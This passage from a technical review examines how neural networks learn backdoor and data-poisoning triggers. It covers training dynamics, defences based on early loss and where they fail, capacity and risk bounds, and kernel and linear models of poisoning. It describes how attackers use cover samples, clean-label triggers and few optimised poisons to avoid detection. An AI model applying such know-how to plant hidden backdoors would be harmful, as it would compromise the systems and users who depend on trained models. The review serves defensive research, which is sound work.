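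The patch was the exception, because in some runs its poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the trained network had a high attack success rate. Wu and colleagues suspect that the patch is too small to survive data augmentation reliably. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that a network trained without augmentation learned the patch within two epochs. It may also be relevant to the earlier work that found the reverse order, which Li and colleagues note tested only simple patch attacks. But Wu's and Li's groups also used different networks, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

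For the blended trigger, Wu and colleagues recorded three further quantities at each epoch.

The forgetting ratio is the share of samples that the network assigns to their given label in one epoch but not in the next. For poisoned samples, it fell as the poisoning rate and trigger strength rose, but it was lower than for clean samples only when both were large enough. The network therefore repeatedly learned and forgot the poisoned samples when they were few or their triggers were faint.

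Gradient agreement measures how consistently different samples pull a weight in the same direction. It is the squared mean of their pulls divided by the variance, averaged over all weights. Poisoned samples agreed much more than clean ones at every rate and strength, especially in early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to all poisoned samples pulling towards one target class, while clean samples pull towards ten.

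Gradient norms, which measure the size of the pull, were also much larger for poisoned samples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the poisoned images, which come from many classes but must all receive the same label. For dirty-label poisons, a simpler explanation is the residual, which rises while the network learns the classes, as in the two-weight example. However, if the norm was taken of a group's average gradient, agreement among the gradients would by itself make it larger, so the measurements of agreement and norm partly overlap.

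At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poisons still had large gradients that agreed with each other, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates, as expected from the residual formula.

The comparison does not fully test the shared-target explanation, because the clean group contains ten classes while the poisoned samples share one label and one trigger. Comparing the poisoned samples with clean images from a single class would show how much of the agreement comes from the label alone.

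### Several target classes

Using the same trigger with several target classes can help separate the effect of the trigger from that of the target. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) measured the early loss for attacks with X target classes. The poisoned loss dropped rapidly only for X = 1. The gap between the poisoned and clean losses shrank as X grew, and at X = 10 the poisoned loss was higher.

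The linear model from the first section gives the same trend, by a calculation that is again the report's own. Take the 500 patched images with all weights at zero, and spread their labels evenly over X of the ten classes. For any one target class, 500/X poisons push its trigger weight up with a residual of 0.9 each, and the others push it down with 0.1 each. The net push, in units of ηα, is

$$0.9\cdot\frac{500}{X} - 0.1\left(500-\frac{500}{X}\right) = \frac{500}{X} - 50 .$$

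This is 450 for one target class, 200 for two, 50 for five and zero for ten. With ten equally common targets, the patch alone does not predict any label. The network has to recognise both the patch and the object, so it can hardly fit the poisons through the trigger before it has learned the classes. That explains why it can learn the poisons more slowly than the clean images. The experiment therefore changes both the agreement of the gradients and the difficulty of the rule.

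### Information in the last hidden layer

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and the activations T of the last hidden layer, separately for each class and for the poisoned samples. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A low I(X;T) within a group means that the layer has discarded most of what distinguishes the group's images from one another.

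The main runs used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 120 epochs without augmentation. The table covers four of the six attacks. WaNet uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger, and the label-consistent attack comes from Turner and colleagues. The second column describes two-dimensional maps of the activations.

| Attack | Poisoned images early in training | I(X;T) of poisoned images late in training |
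|---|---|---|
| Patch | Separate cluster | Higher than in clean classes |
| Blended image | Separate, compact cluster | Close to zero |
| WaNet | Mixed with clean images | Higher than for the blended image |
| Label-consistent | Scattered among clean clusters | Lower than for clean images |

Liu and colleagues infer that the network retains both the patch and the original object with the patch trigger, but little besides the trigger with the blended one. So two attacks whose loss falls fast in Li and colleagues' study can affect the hidden layer very differently. The trends were similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The patched images stood out less with another network, VGG16.

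The label-consistent attack is not directly comparable with the others. Its poisoned samples are target-class images that keep their correct label, with adversarial perturbations and a trigger in all four corners. Liu and colleagues also used a different poisoning rate so that the attack would succeed about as often as the others. They poisoned 25% of the target class (1,250 images), but 10% of every class (5,000 images in total) for the dirty-label attacks. After relabelling, 53% of the images labelled as the target class are poisoned in the dirty-label runs (5,000 of 9,500), compared with 25% in the label-consistent run. The curve for the whole target class therefore depends on this proportion as well as the kind of attack. Liu and colleagues warn that the different rates complicate comparisons.

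A more basic doubt is whether I(X;T) measures learning at all in an ordinary network. Such a network is deterministic and its activations are real numbers, so different images almost always give different activations. The activations T then identify the image exactly, and I(X;T) equals log n for n images whatever the network has learned. Earlier studies got curves that changed during training by rounding the activations or adding noise when they measured them, but the results depended on how coarsely they rounded. Liu and colleagues instead add random noise to the activations during training too, which makes the noise part of the network. The mutual information is then well defined, but it describes a noisy network rather than the kind people normally train.

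It also has to be estimated from samples. Liu and colleagues checked their estimator on cases with a known answer. For the link between the presence of the trigger and the label, it gave 0.1929, and the true value is 0.1936. But the trigger is either present or absent, while the last hidden layer has 512 dimensions, so the estimator may be less accurate there. Halving the noise raised all the values but preserved the main patterns, so the ordering of the attacks is more trustworthy than the exact values.

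### Attacks that networks learn late

Defences still start from the observation that networks learn poisoned samples early. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists three successors to Anti-Backdoor Learning. Two separate suspected poisons from clean data during training, and the third uses a causal model to disentangle triggers from the true classes. Cases where such defences fail are a useful source of counterexamples.

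Wu and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 images that the defence isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although a random selection would have contained about 25. The attack makes poisoned images hard to classify, so they may have kept a higher loss than easy clean images. If the rates refer to the whole training set, 10% means that every image of the target class was poisoned, and the defence would only have found that class.

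Clean-label attacks can be weak. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports success rates of 48% for the sinusoid attack and 2% for the label-consistent attack when 10% of the target class is poisoned. The study raised the poisoned share to 50% for its main tests. It also found that patterns learned from weak attacks are harder to distinguish from easily learned clean patterns.

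Pretraining can reverse the order even for dirty-label poisons. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) examined classifiers built on a pretrained network, with poison only in the new training data. The model learned patched images at about the same pace as clean ones, and images with a blended trigger more slowly. When Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated the 1% or 5% of samples with the lowest loss, it selected clean samples. As with the pretrained text classifiers of Kirci and Gursoy, the likely reason is that the network already has good features for the clean classes, so it does not learn the trigger first.

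Attackers can also slow the learning with cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. In the linear model, each cover sample from another class reduces the "bird" weight on the trigger, and the reduction gets larger as that weight grows. The trigger alone then no longer determines the label. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), poisoned samples are usually learned early when triggers are large and poisoning rates are high, but not reliably when triggers are small, poisoning rates are low, or the attacker uses cover samples.

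Networks often learn poisoned samples early, but not always. Whether they do depends on the trigger, its strength, the poisoning rate, and how much the network has already learned about the clean classes.

### What an average loss can hide

Even where the average loss on poisons falls first, the loss on some of them may fall later. Suppose a network has fitted 4,900 of 5,000 poisons perfectly and still has the untrained loss of 2.3 on the other 100. The average is 0.046, which looks like zero on a plot. Li and colleagues warn of this, and note that two of their attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisons. A defence that removed every low-loss sample could leave enough poisons to plant the backdoor again.

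*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that most samples with a low loss after training were poisoned, but that some clean samples also had a low loss. Its defence therefore keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, raises the loss on the rest and ranks the samples again, which concentrates the poisons further.

A falling loss also doesn't show which pattern the network used. This matters most for clean-label poisons, which the network can fit without the trigger. Turner and colleagues determined which pattern the network used for their perturbed cars by removing the patch and measuring the loss again. Without such a test, or the attack success rate at the same epoch, a loss near zero shows that the network has fitted the samples, but not that it has learned the backdoor.

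## Capacity and risk bounds that do not follow training, 2021 to 2024

A group of theorems published between 2021 and 2024 treat the learner as a black box that returns some classifier with low error on the poisoned training set, and derive how any such classifier must behave on triggered inputs. They do not model training, so they do not describe the order in which a network fits its samples.

### Memorisation capacity

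Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum published one such analysis in 2021. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) gives the current version. Inputs belong to one of two classes, and the learner picks its classifier from a fixed family, such as all linear classifiers. The family contains a classifier h* that labels every input correctly. The attacker creates dirty-label poisons by drawing m random samples from the non-target class, adding a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and relabeling them as the target class. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in the family must fit the whole poisoned training set, and the classifier the learner returns must, with high probability, have an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε, however many clean samples there are.

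The memorisation capacity of a family of classifiers is the largest number k of non-overlapping input sets that the family can label arbitrarily, with one label per set. For each of the 2^k possible labellings, some classifier in the family must produce those labels and still agree with h* on clean data with probability 1. For backdoors, each set must consist of the non-target inputs with one of the permitted triggers added. "Memorisation" here means giving a whole region an arbitrary label, not fitting one sample through its own details.

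Clean data can practically never fall in such a region, because a classifier that relabelled the region would then disagree with h* on clean data. The capacity therefore measures how much freedom the family still has to label other inputs after fitting the clean data. It is at most the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the family can give every combination of labels.

Manoj proves that the capacity determines whether an attack exists. If it is zero, no attack meets the conditions. If it is at least 1, some trigger works with a poison count of order

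$$m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. A capacity of k allows k backdoors with different triggers at once.

The proof treats the poisoned set as two learning problems that share one classifier. Some classifier in the family fits both the clean and the poisoned samples, so a learner that minimises training error makes no mistakes on either. The poisoned samples are random draws from the triggered inputs, so a classifier that fits enough of them will also give most new triggered inputs the same label.

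The number of clean samples does not appear in the formula, so the result depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training set. This agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for language models. But the formula's value grows with the VC dimension, and so with model size, whereas in their experiments the number of poisoned samples an attack needed stayed nearly constant across models of very different sizes.

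It also requires far more poisons than attackers need. A linear classifier on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has a VC dimension of about 3,072. By this report's calculation, with ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant set to 1, m is about 30,000 poisons. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 poisons for a deep network, which has a much larger VC dimension.

With fewer poisons than the formula requires, a classifier may memorise all of them without having a backdoor. A linear classifier can do this with m weights, one for a detail unique to each relabelled truck. The theorem rules this out only when m is well above the VC dimension, which cannot happen here because m independent details make the VC dimension at least m.

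### A trigger in an unused direction

The linear case shows where spare capacity can come from. Suppose the clean inputs have d coordinates but lie in a subspace of only s dimensions. The dark corner in Gu and colleagues' digits is an example, because its pixels are zero in every clean image. Let v be a direction of length one at right angles to the subspace, and let the trigger be αv. Let w* be weights that classify the clean data correctly, R the largest size of w*·x on clean inputs, and t = ±1 the target label. The following weights then contain a backdoor:

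$$\hat w = w^* + t\,\frac{2R}{\alpha}\,v .$$

The output stays at w*·x on a clean input, because v·x is zero, and becomes w*·x + 2Rt on a triggered input. Since w*·x lies between −R and R, the sign of the triggered output is always t. Manoj shows that the capacity is at least d − s, the number of unused directions.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. A random unit vector typically has a component of length only about √(s/d) in the subspace. If that length is less than the distance γ between the clean data and the boundary, the trigger does not change the true class and the attack still works. This requires d to be at least of order s/γ².

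The strength α affects only how much weight the classifier needs on v, and halving α doubles that weight. In this theory, a barely visible trigger therefore works as well as a bright one, although Wu and colleagues found that networks fit faint triggers more slowly.

A limit on the length of the weights removes this equivalence. Suppose training requires an output of at least 1 in favour of every label. Fitting the clean data then takes weights of length 1/γ, where γ is the widest margin on that data. A trigger no longer than γ would have to move a truck's output from −1 or below to 1 or above, which takes weights of length at least 2/γ. Manoj proves that a learner limited to weights of length 1/γ cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned set, so the remaining training error is a warning of poisoning. Consistent with this, Cinà and colleagues found in experiments that stronger regularisation made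 their models learn the backdoor more slowly.

Linear classifiers have zero capacity if the clean data fill a solid convex region and triggered inputs must stay inside it, because two linear classifiers that agree on almost all of the region agree on all of it. A more flexible family can have nonzero capacity even when the data fill the whole space. If the true labels switch s times along an interval and the learner can use up to d switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because relabelling an isolated point takes two switches.

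However, the definition requires agreement on clean data with probability 1, so zero capacity does not rule out a backdoor that lowers clean accuracy very slightly. Few directions in photographs are completely unused, so it is more useful to ask how much the clean and triggered inputs overlap.

### The overlap between clean and triggered inputs

Xian and colleagues proposed the adaptability hypothesis in 2023. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* as the claim that a good attack should change the predicted values, presumably those for clean inputs, only slightly. Triggered inputs should therefore lie far from clean ones. The hypothesis does not quantify how well a given attack will work, but Wang and colleagues derived bounds that do.

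In their main setting there are two classes, and each sample becomes a poison with probability ρ, the poisoning rate. The attacker adds αv to it and labels it as the target class, whatever its true class. The learner estimates the probability of each label. Write μ(x) for the density of clean inputs and P(x) for the true probability that a clean input x belongs to the non-target class. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible estimate of that probability on the poisoned data, in a calculation that is the report's own:

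$$f(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\mu(x)\,P(x)}{(1-\rho)\,\mu(x) + \rho\,\mu(x-\alpha v)} .$$

Where triggered inputs are rare, the second term in the denominator is negligible and f equals P, so the model handles clean inputs correctly. Where clean inputs are rare, the first term is negligible and f is close to zero, so the model chooses the target class. Even a perfect learner can make mistakes where the two kinds of input overlap.

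Wang and colleagues bound the resulting errors by

$$\text{clean risk} \le \frac{R}{1-\rho} + C\Big(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\Big)^{\kappa}, \qquad \text{triggered risk} \le \frac{R}{\rho} + C\Big(\frac{h}{\rho}\Big)^{\kappa}.$$

Here R is the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, where risk is the average loss between the model's estimate and the right probability. The bounds depend on the overlap through h, the probability that a clean input lies further than α/4 from its class mean along v, using the class for which this probability is larger. The constants C and κ, with κ between 0 and 1, depend on the loss function. The bounds assume that the density of each class falls with distance from its mean, and that the trigger is at least four times as long as the distance between the class means along v.

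For many classical learning methods, R goes to zero as the training set grows, but h does not, because h depends only on the trigger and the clean data. A lower bound shows that some damage from overlap is unavoidable once R is small.

Low-variance directions make effective triggers because few clean inputs lie far from their class mean along them. If each class has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ along v, h is roughly e^(−α²/(32σ²)), by a standard estimate. Halving σ helps the attacker as much as doubling α. Wang and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions with the same covariance in both classes and a fixed poisoning rate, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction of lowest variance. Later work on linear models gives an exact result of this kind. If the variance along v is zero, a trigger of any strength succeeds, as in Manoj's linear case.

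With positive variance, the strength must grow like the square root of log n. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if both risks shrink as fast as the risk of a model trained on clean data. More data makes that standard stricter, so the overlap has to shrink too. Going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies the required strength by only about 1.4.

They tested the trigger direction on two classes of points in the plane. The triggered error was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the two class means. But that was also the direction of lowest variance, so the test cannot separate the effect of low variance from that of avoiding the class feature.

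Wang and colleagues tested trigger strength on handwritten digits by poisoning 5% of the images with a patch and raising the patch's pixel value from 1 to 30 out of 255. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 72% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 82% to 99%. Both trends fit the bounds, since overlap lowers both accuracies. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar but are harder to interpret, because the patch replaced the original pixels. Even a value of 1 puts a nearly black square on the photograph, which can be a large change.

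### Correctly labelled samples without a trigger

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, asked how much harm correctly labelled samples can do. Their attacker uses no trigger and, as in *Poison Frogs!*, aims to make the learner misclassify one test input. The attacker knows that input and the training set, and may add any number of correctly labelled samples. The attackable rate is the probability that such an attack can succeed on a random test input.

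One of their examples compares two learners that fit every training set perfectly. Inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the positive points form an interval, which is empty here, so every point is negative. One learner returns the shortest interval that fits the data, which is always empty, so the attacker can do nothing. The other returns the longest interval that contains no negative sample. To attack a test point, the attacker adds correctly labelled negative samples everywhere except in the gap around it. That gap becomes the longest, and the learner labels the test point positive. The attackable rate is close to zero for the first learner and 100% for the second, so zero training error alone does not determine how vulnerable a learner is.

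For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate if the data may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A margin makes a guarantee possible, but in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. This holds for the support vector machine, which returns the largest-margin classifier, even if the attacker may add only one sample. With 3,072 dimensions and a permitted attackable rate of 5%, their lower bound for the support vector machine is about 690 million training samples, by this report's calculation. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the same kind of solution, so its preference for a wide margin offers no general protection.

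*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives a more moderate result for an attacker who can replace a share ρ of the training set, with any labels. The lowest error that a learner can guarantee on targeted inputs is of order VC·ρ. This bound depends on the share of poisoned samples, whereas Manoj's theorem depends on their number. A likely reason is that the targeted input is an ordinary one, so more clean data helps the learner classify it. More clean data provides no information about triggered inputs if they lie in a region where clean data never occurs.

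### Bounds for clean-label triggers

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved bounds for attacks that do use a trigger. They hold for any training algorithm and for all networks of a given width and depth. If c is the poisoned share of the target class, then with high probability

$$\text{clean error} \;\le\; \frac{4-2c}{1-c}\times\text{training error} \;+\; \text{terms that shrink like } 1/\sqrt{n}.$$

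The proof relies on the unpoisoned samples still being random draws from the clean data. The factor is about 4.2 at c = 10% and becomes infinite when the attacker poisons the whole target class. In that case, Turner and colleagues' networks misclassified every clean image of the class.

Low training error does not by itself guarantee that a clean-label trigger works on other classes, because the training set contains no triggered image from them. Yu and colleagues add three conditions, which compare the poisoned network F with a network G trained on clean data:

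1. G gives triggered images of the target class a low probability of belonging to that class.
2. The trigger looks much the same on images of every class.
3. The difference between F and G in the probability of the target class is about the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger.

Suppose the target class is "bird". If F fits the poisoned birds, it gives them a high probability of being birds, while G gives them a low one, so the difference between the networks is large on these images. By the third condition, the difference is also large on the trigger alone. Triggered images of frogs contain much the same trigger, so by the same condition the difference is large on them too, and F classifies them as birds.

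The first condition formalises the idea behind Turner and colleagues' image perturbations. A bird image with a patch but no such perturbation does not meet it, because a clean network still recognises the bird. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the plain clean-label attack.

The third condition assumes that poisoning makes the network respond to the trigger and not to the image under it, which is much of what a theory of training would have to explain. Yu and colleagues connect this condition to shortcuts, which are triggers that let a linear classifier separate poisoned from clean images. The informal version of their result guarantees that the condition holds for some networks that fit the data, but gradient descent may not find one of them.

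They measured substitutes for the first and third conditions on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and each pixel changed by at most 16 out of 255. The substitutes were the clean network's loss on triggered images, which should be high, and the loss of a small network that tells triggered from clean images, which should be low.

| Trigger | Clean network's loss | Small network's loss | Attack success rate |
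|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Shortcut noise | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Adversarial noise, different for each image | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Adversarial noise, same for all images | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Adversarial and shortcut noise combined | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |

These success rates include images of the target class, so 10% means no effect. The pattern supports the claim that a trigger needs both properties, but it does not show how close the bound is to the actual error.

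### Dividing by the poisoning rate

Yu and colleagues' bound on the triggered error contains the average training loss divided by c, and Wang and colleagues' contains R divided by ρ. The division covers the case where all of the remaining loss falls on the poisoned samples. As an example constructed for this report, suppose a network has an average training loss of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and some of the 5,000 bird images carry the patch.

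| Poisoned birds | Share of the birds | Share of the training set | Highest possible average loss on the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |

A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% for "bird", so the first row is informative. A loss of 1 corresponds to 37%, which may not be enough for the network to predict "bird". A loss of 10 is far worse than an untrained network's 2.3, so the last row is uninformative. Dividing by c, the share of the birds, gives numbers ten times smaller, but only because the bound's unstated constant hides the missing factor of ten.

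Turner and colleagues used 75 dirty-label images, which were 0.15% of the training set. At that rate, R/ρ is below 10% only if R is below 0.015%. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate goes to zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

The worst case behind the division can occur, because a network that fits every clean image and ignores the trigger would have all its loss on dirty-label poisons. Trained networks often fit the poisons first, as in Li and colleagues' experiments. But a bound that holds for every algorithm must also cover the network that ignores the trigger, so this order cannot tighten it.

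The theorems can establish whether a family of classifiers has the capacity for a backdoor, and when a classifier that fits the poisoned samples must also respond to the trigger on new inputs. Like any theory of the trained model alone, they don't explain which samples the network fits first or why gradient descent leads it to rely on the trigger.

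## Linear and kernel models of poisoned training, 2022 to 2026

To get more precise results than these bounds, theorists need a model whose training they can solve, and most such models are linear. Linear models can also describe very wide neural networks when they train in the lazy regime, where a network's output is approximately linear in its weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

Let θ be the weights of a network, θ₀ their starting values, and f the output, which is a single number when there are two classes. For small changes in the weights,

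$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient in this formula does not depend on the current weights, so it acts as a fixed list of features φ(x), one for each weight. The neural tangent kernel is then K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that this kernel stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) explains that training such a network with the squared loss is equivalent to linear regression on the features φ(x).

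The speed of training follows from the kernel. The derivation here is the report's own, although the result is standard. Let r be the list of residuals y_i − f(x_i). A gradient step on half the summed squared error adds η times the sum of r_i φ(x_i) to the weights. This changes the output on sample j by η times the sum of K(x_j, x_i) r_i, so the new residuals are r − ηKr, where K is the matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training samples. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue ω, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηω. After t steps,

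$$\text{error}(t) = (1-\eta\omega)^t\,\text{error}(0) \approx e^{-\eta\omega t}\,\text{error}(0).$$

Training therefore removes the errors with large eigenvalues first.

A trigger can produce a large kernel eigenvalue. In the linear model with inputs x_i + αv, where nothing else points along v, the trigger adds α² to the kernel value of every pair of poisoned samples. The error shared by all m poisoned samples then has an eigenvalue of about mα², if the rest of the kernel contributes little to it. A detail found in only one image, with squared length q, has an eigenvalue of about q. With m = 500, α² = 1 and q = 10, the model learns the trigger 50 times faster than it memorises any single image.

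But images of the same class also share features. A pattern of strength s in all 5,000 birds has an eigenvalue of about 5,000s², so the model learns a trigger on 500 images faster than this pattern only if α is more than about 3.2 times s. With 50 poisons, α must be more than 10 times s. This fits the earlier findings that networks learn the patch faster at higher poisoning rates and that pretrained networks can fit the clean images first.

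The eigenvalue sets only the speed of learning. The shared error must also be large at the start, which it is when all the poisons have the same wrong label, but not when their labels are split evenly among ten target classes.

### What Hayase and Oh found with the kernel

Hayase and Oh trained a WideResNet to distinguish trucks from deer in CIFAR-10 and poisoned the training data with the sinusoid trigger of Barni and colleagues. With randomly chosen dirty-label poisons, the attack success rate was 21% for 10 poisons, 79% for 100 and 95% for 1,000. With poisons designed using a tangent kernel, it was 72% for 10 and 91% for 30, so the number of poisons needed depends strongly on which samples the attacker uses.

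They also derived how much a single poison changes the output on a triggered test input in kernel regression:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\langle x_p, x_a\rangle}{\langle x_p, x_p\rangle}\,\big(y_p - f(x_p)\big).$$

Here x_p is the poison, y_p its label, x_a the triggered test input and f the model trained on clean data. The angle brackets denote the kernel after removing the part of the features that the clean samples already determine. A poison can therefore affect the model only through features that the clean data do not determine, much like the unused directions in Manoj's theorem.

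The last factor is the clean model's residual on the poison. With labels of 1 and −1, the residual is about 2 for a dirty-label poison. It is close to zero for a clean-label poison that the clean model already fits, so adding that sample changes almost nothing. This last inference is the report's own, but it applies the 2018 explanation of weak clean-label poisons to a different model.

To see why so few poisons suffice, Hayase and Oh compared the tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, which decreases as two inputs get farther apart. After training on a single poison, regression with the tangent kernel assigned the target label to every triggered image used to design the attack, while the Laplace kernel did so for only 11% of them with ten poisons. Clean accuracy was 93% in both cases.

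The tangent kernel carries what a model learns from one triggered input over to very different inputs, as a three-dimensional example shows. The clean points form two long parallel lines, one per class, and the trigger moves a point off their plane. Under the tangent kernel, one poison near the middle of a line flips the predictions for all triggered points of that class. Under the Laplace kernel, it flips only one prediction, because the poison's influence is negligible more than ten units away.

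The experiments also reveal a problem with the lazy picture. Hayase and Oh designed ten poisons with each of three tangent kernels and then trained the real network on them:

| Source of the kernel | Attack success rate in the real network |
|---|---|
| The network at its random starting weights | 11% |
| An infinitely wide network | 23% |
| The network after training on clean data | 72% |

The poisons worked well on the kernel models they were designed for. In the real network, the poisons designed using the starting weights did worse than random ones. Hayase and Oh conclude that the first two kernels are less accurate models of the network's training. The features that matter for the backdoor seem to develop during training, which a theory with fixed features leaves out.

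Even the kernel of the trained network overestimated the attack's success rate when there were very few poisoned samples. With one, it predicted 85%, but the network reached only 11%. With 30, it predicted 96%, and the network reached 91%.

### Orthogonality and linearity

In 2024, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, used the same expansion to explain why a backdoor survives while the network learns the clean task. They treat training as two stages. The network first learns the backdoor, ending at weights θ_b, and then learns the clean task, ending at θ_c. Orthogonality means that for every triggered input x_b,

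$$\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b) = 0.$$

In words, the second stage moves the weights only in directions that do not affect the output on triggered inputs. If the linear expansion around θ_b is exact, the output on those inputs stays the same. This is their first theorem, and it follows almost directly from the definition. When orthogonality holds only approximately, they bound the backdoor's later loss by twice its loss after the first stage plus a term that grows with the kernel values between clean and triggered samples.

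The step that introduces those kernel values assumes that the matrix of clean features is invertible, which would require exactly as many clean samples as weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound is best read as a qualitative argument.

Formally, linearity means that some hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a straight line, captures the network's backdoor behaviour. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues select the neurons that respond most strongly to poisoned samples and add random noise to their inputs. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the changes in output from the changes in input. The score is the share of the variation in output that the regression explains, so 1 means perfectly linear.

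They measure orthogonality as the angle between the average gradient for a batch of 1,024 clean samples and the average gradient for triggered samples. They count about 70 degrees as orthogonal. This angle describes one moment in training, whereas the definition concerns the whole movement of the weights in the second stage. The table shows scores for a ResNet-18 after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Attack success rate |
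|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 79° | 0.99 | 100% |
| Blended image | 73° | 1.00 | 100% |
| Sinusoid | 72° | 0.77 | 100% |
| WaNet (warping) | 65° | 0.82 | 99% |
| DFST (image filter) | 64° | 0.79 | 100% |
| Instagram filter | 62° | 0.82 | 100% |
| Imitated reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99% |
| Composite (ordinary features in combination) | 43° | 0.68 | 94% |

Seven of the 13 attacks in the full comparison have linearity scores above 0.9. The other six, listed last in the table, depart from linearity. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the sinusoid attack has an angle of 72 degrees and WaNet slightly above 65, although they write that all six are below 65. The composite attack departs furthest from linearity. Its trigger consists of features that also occur in clean images, so the network needs the same features for both tasks.

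Restricting the attack to one source class has a similar effect. When the trigger worked only on images of that class, the patch's angle fell to about 50 degrees, because the network had to recognise the class as well as the patch. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% changed the angle only from 78 to 80 degrees.

All these attacks succeeded, including those with small angles and low linearity, so a network can learn a backdoor without a large angle or high linearity. These properties may be more related to how easily a defender can remove the backdoor. Fine-pruning, which deletes suspicious neurons and retrains the network, reduced the patch's success rate to 1.5% but left the composite attack at 91%. The relationship is inconsistent, however, since fine-pruning removed the Instagram trigger almost completely but left the sinusoid at 79%.

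The two stages are also less separate than the theory assumes. After ten epochs, most attacks succeeded almost every time, but clean accuracy had also reached 68% to 82%, compared with roughly 90% to 94% at the end of training. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues trained on the poisoned set for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for 100, and the patch still worked every time. By contrast, Souly and colleagues' language models gradually lost their backdoors under clean training, so orthogonality cannot have held exactly in those models.

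### The peak in trigger strength

The most exact results concern plain linear classifiers. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight such a classifier puts on the trigger after training. They assume that the inputs of each class are normally distributed, with mean μ for class 1, −μ for class −1, and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The attacker makes dirty-label poisons from class −1 samples, with trigger αv and poisoning rate ρ.

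The classifier's weights w minimise the average loss plus λ/2 times the squared length of w. The number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of samples, so random errors in the weights remain, as they do on real data. In older theory these errors vanish because the samples far outnumber the dimensions. Flynn and colleagues also assume that the trigger direction v is unrelated to the class feature μ, meaning that v is nearly perpendicular to both μ and Σμ.

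For the squared loss, the expected trigger alignment h = w·v approaches

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

$$A=\rho b\,[1+2(1-\rho)a],\qquad B=1+a,\qquad C=\rho b\,[1+(1-\rho)a].$$

The number a measures how useful the class feature is, and b how freely the classifier can put weight on v:

$$a=\tau\,\mu^{\top}(\lambda I+\tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu,\qquad b=\tau\,v^{\top}(\lambda I+\tau\Sigma)^{-1}v.$$

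The factor τ lies between 0 and 1. It depends on λ, Σ and the ratio of dimensions to samples, but not on the trigger's strength or the poisoning rate.

The alignment rises with α at first, peaks at α² = B/C, and then falls. For example, if ρ = 5% and a = b = 1, then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, so the peak is at α = √(2/0.0975), or about 4.5. The table gives this report's own calculations from the formulas. The residual is 1 minus the average output on new poisoned samples, and the class alignment is w·μ.

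| Training strength α | Residual | Trigger alignment h | Class alignment | α times h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.07 | 0.452 | 0.07 |
| 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.468 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.485 | 1.41 |

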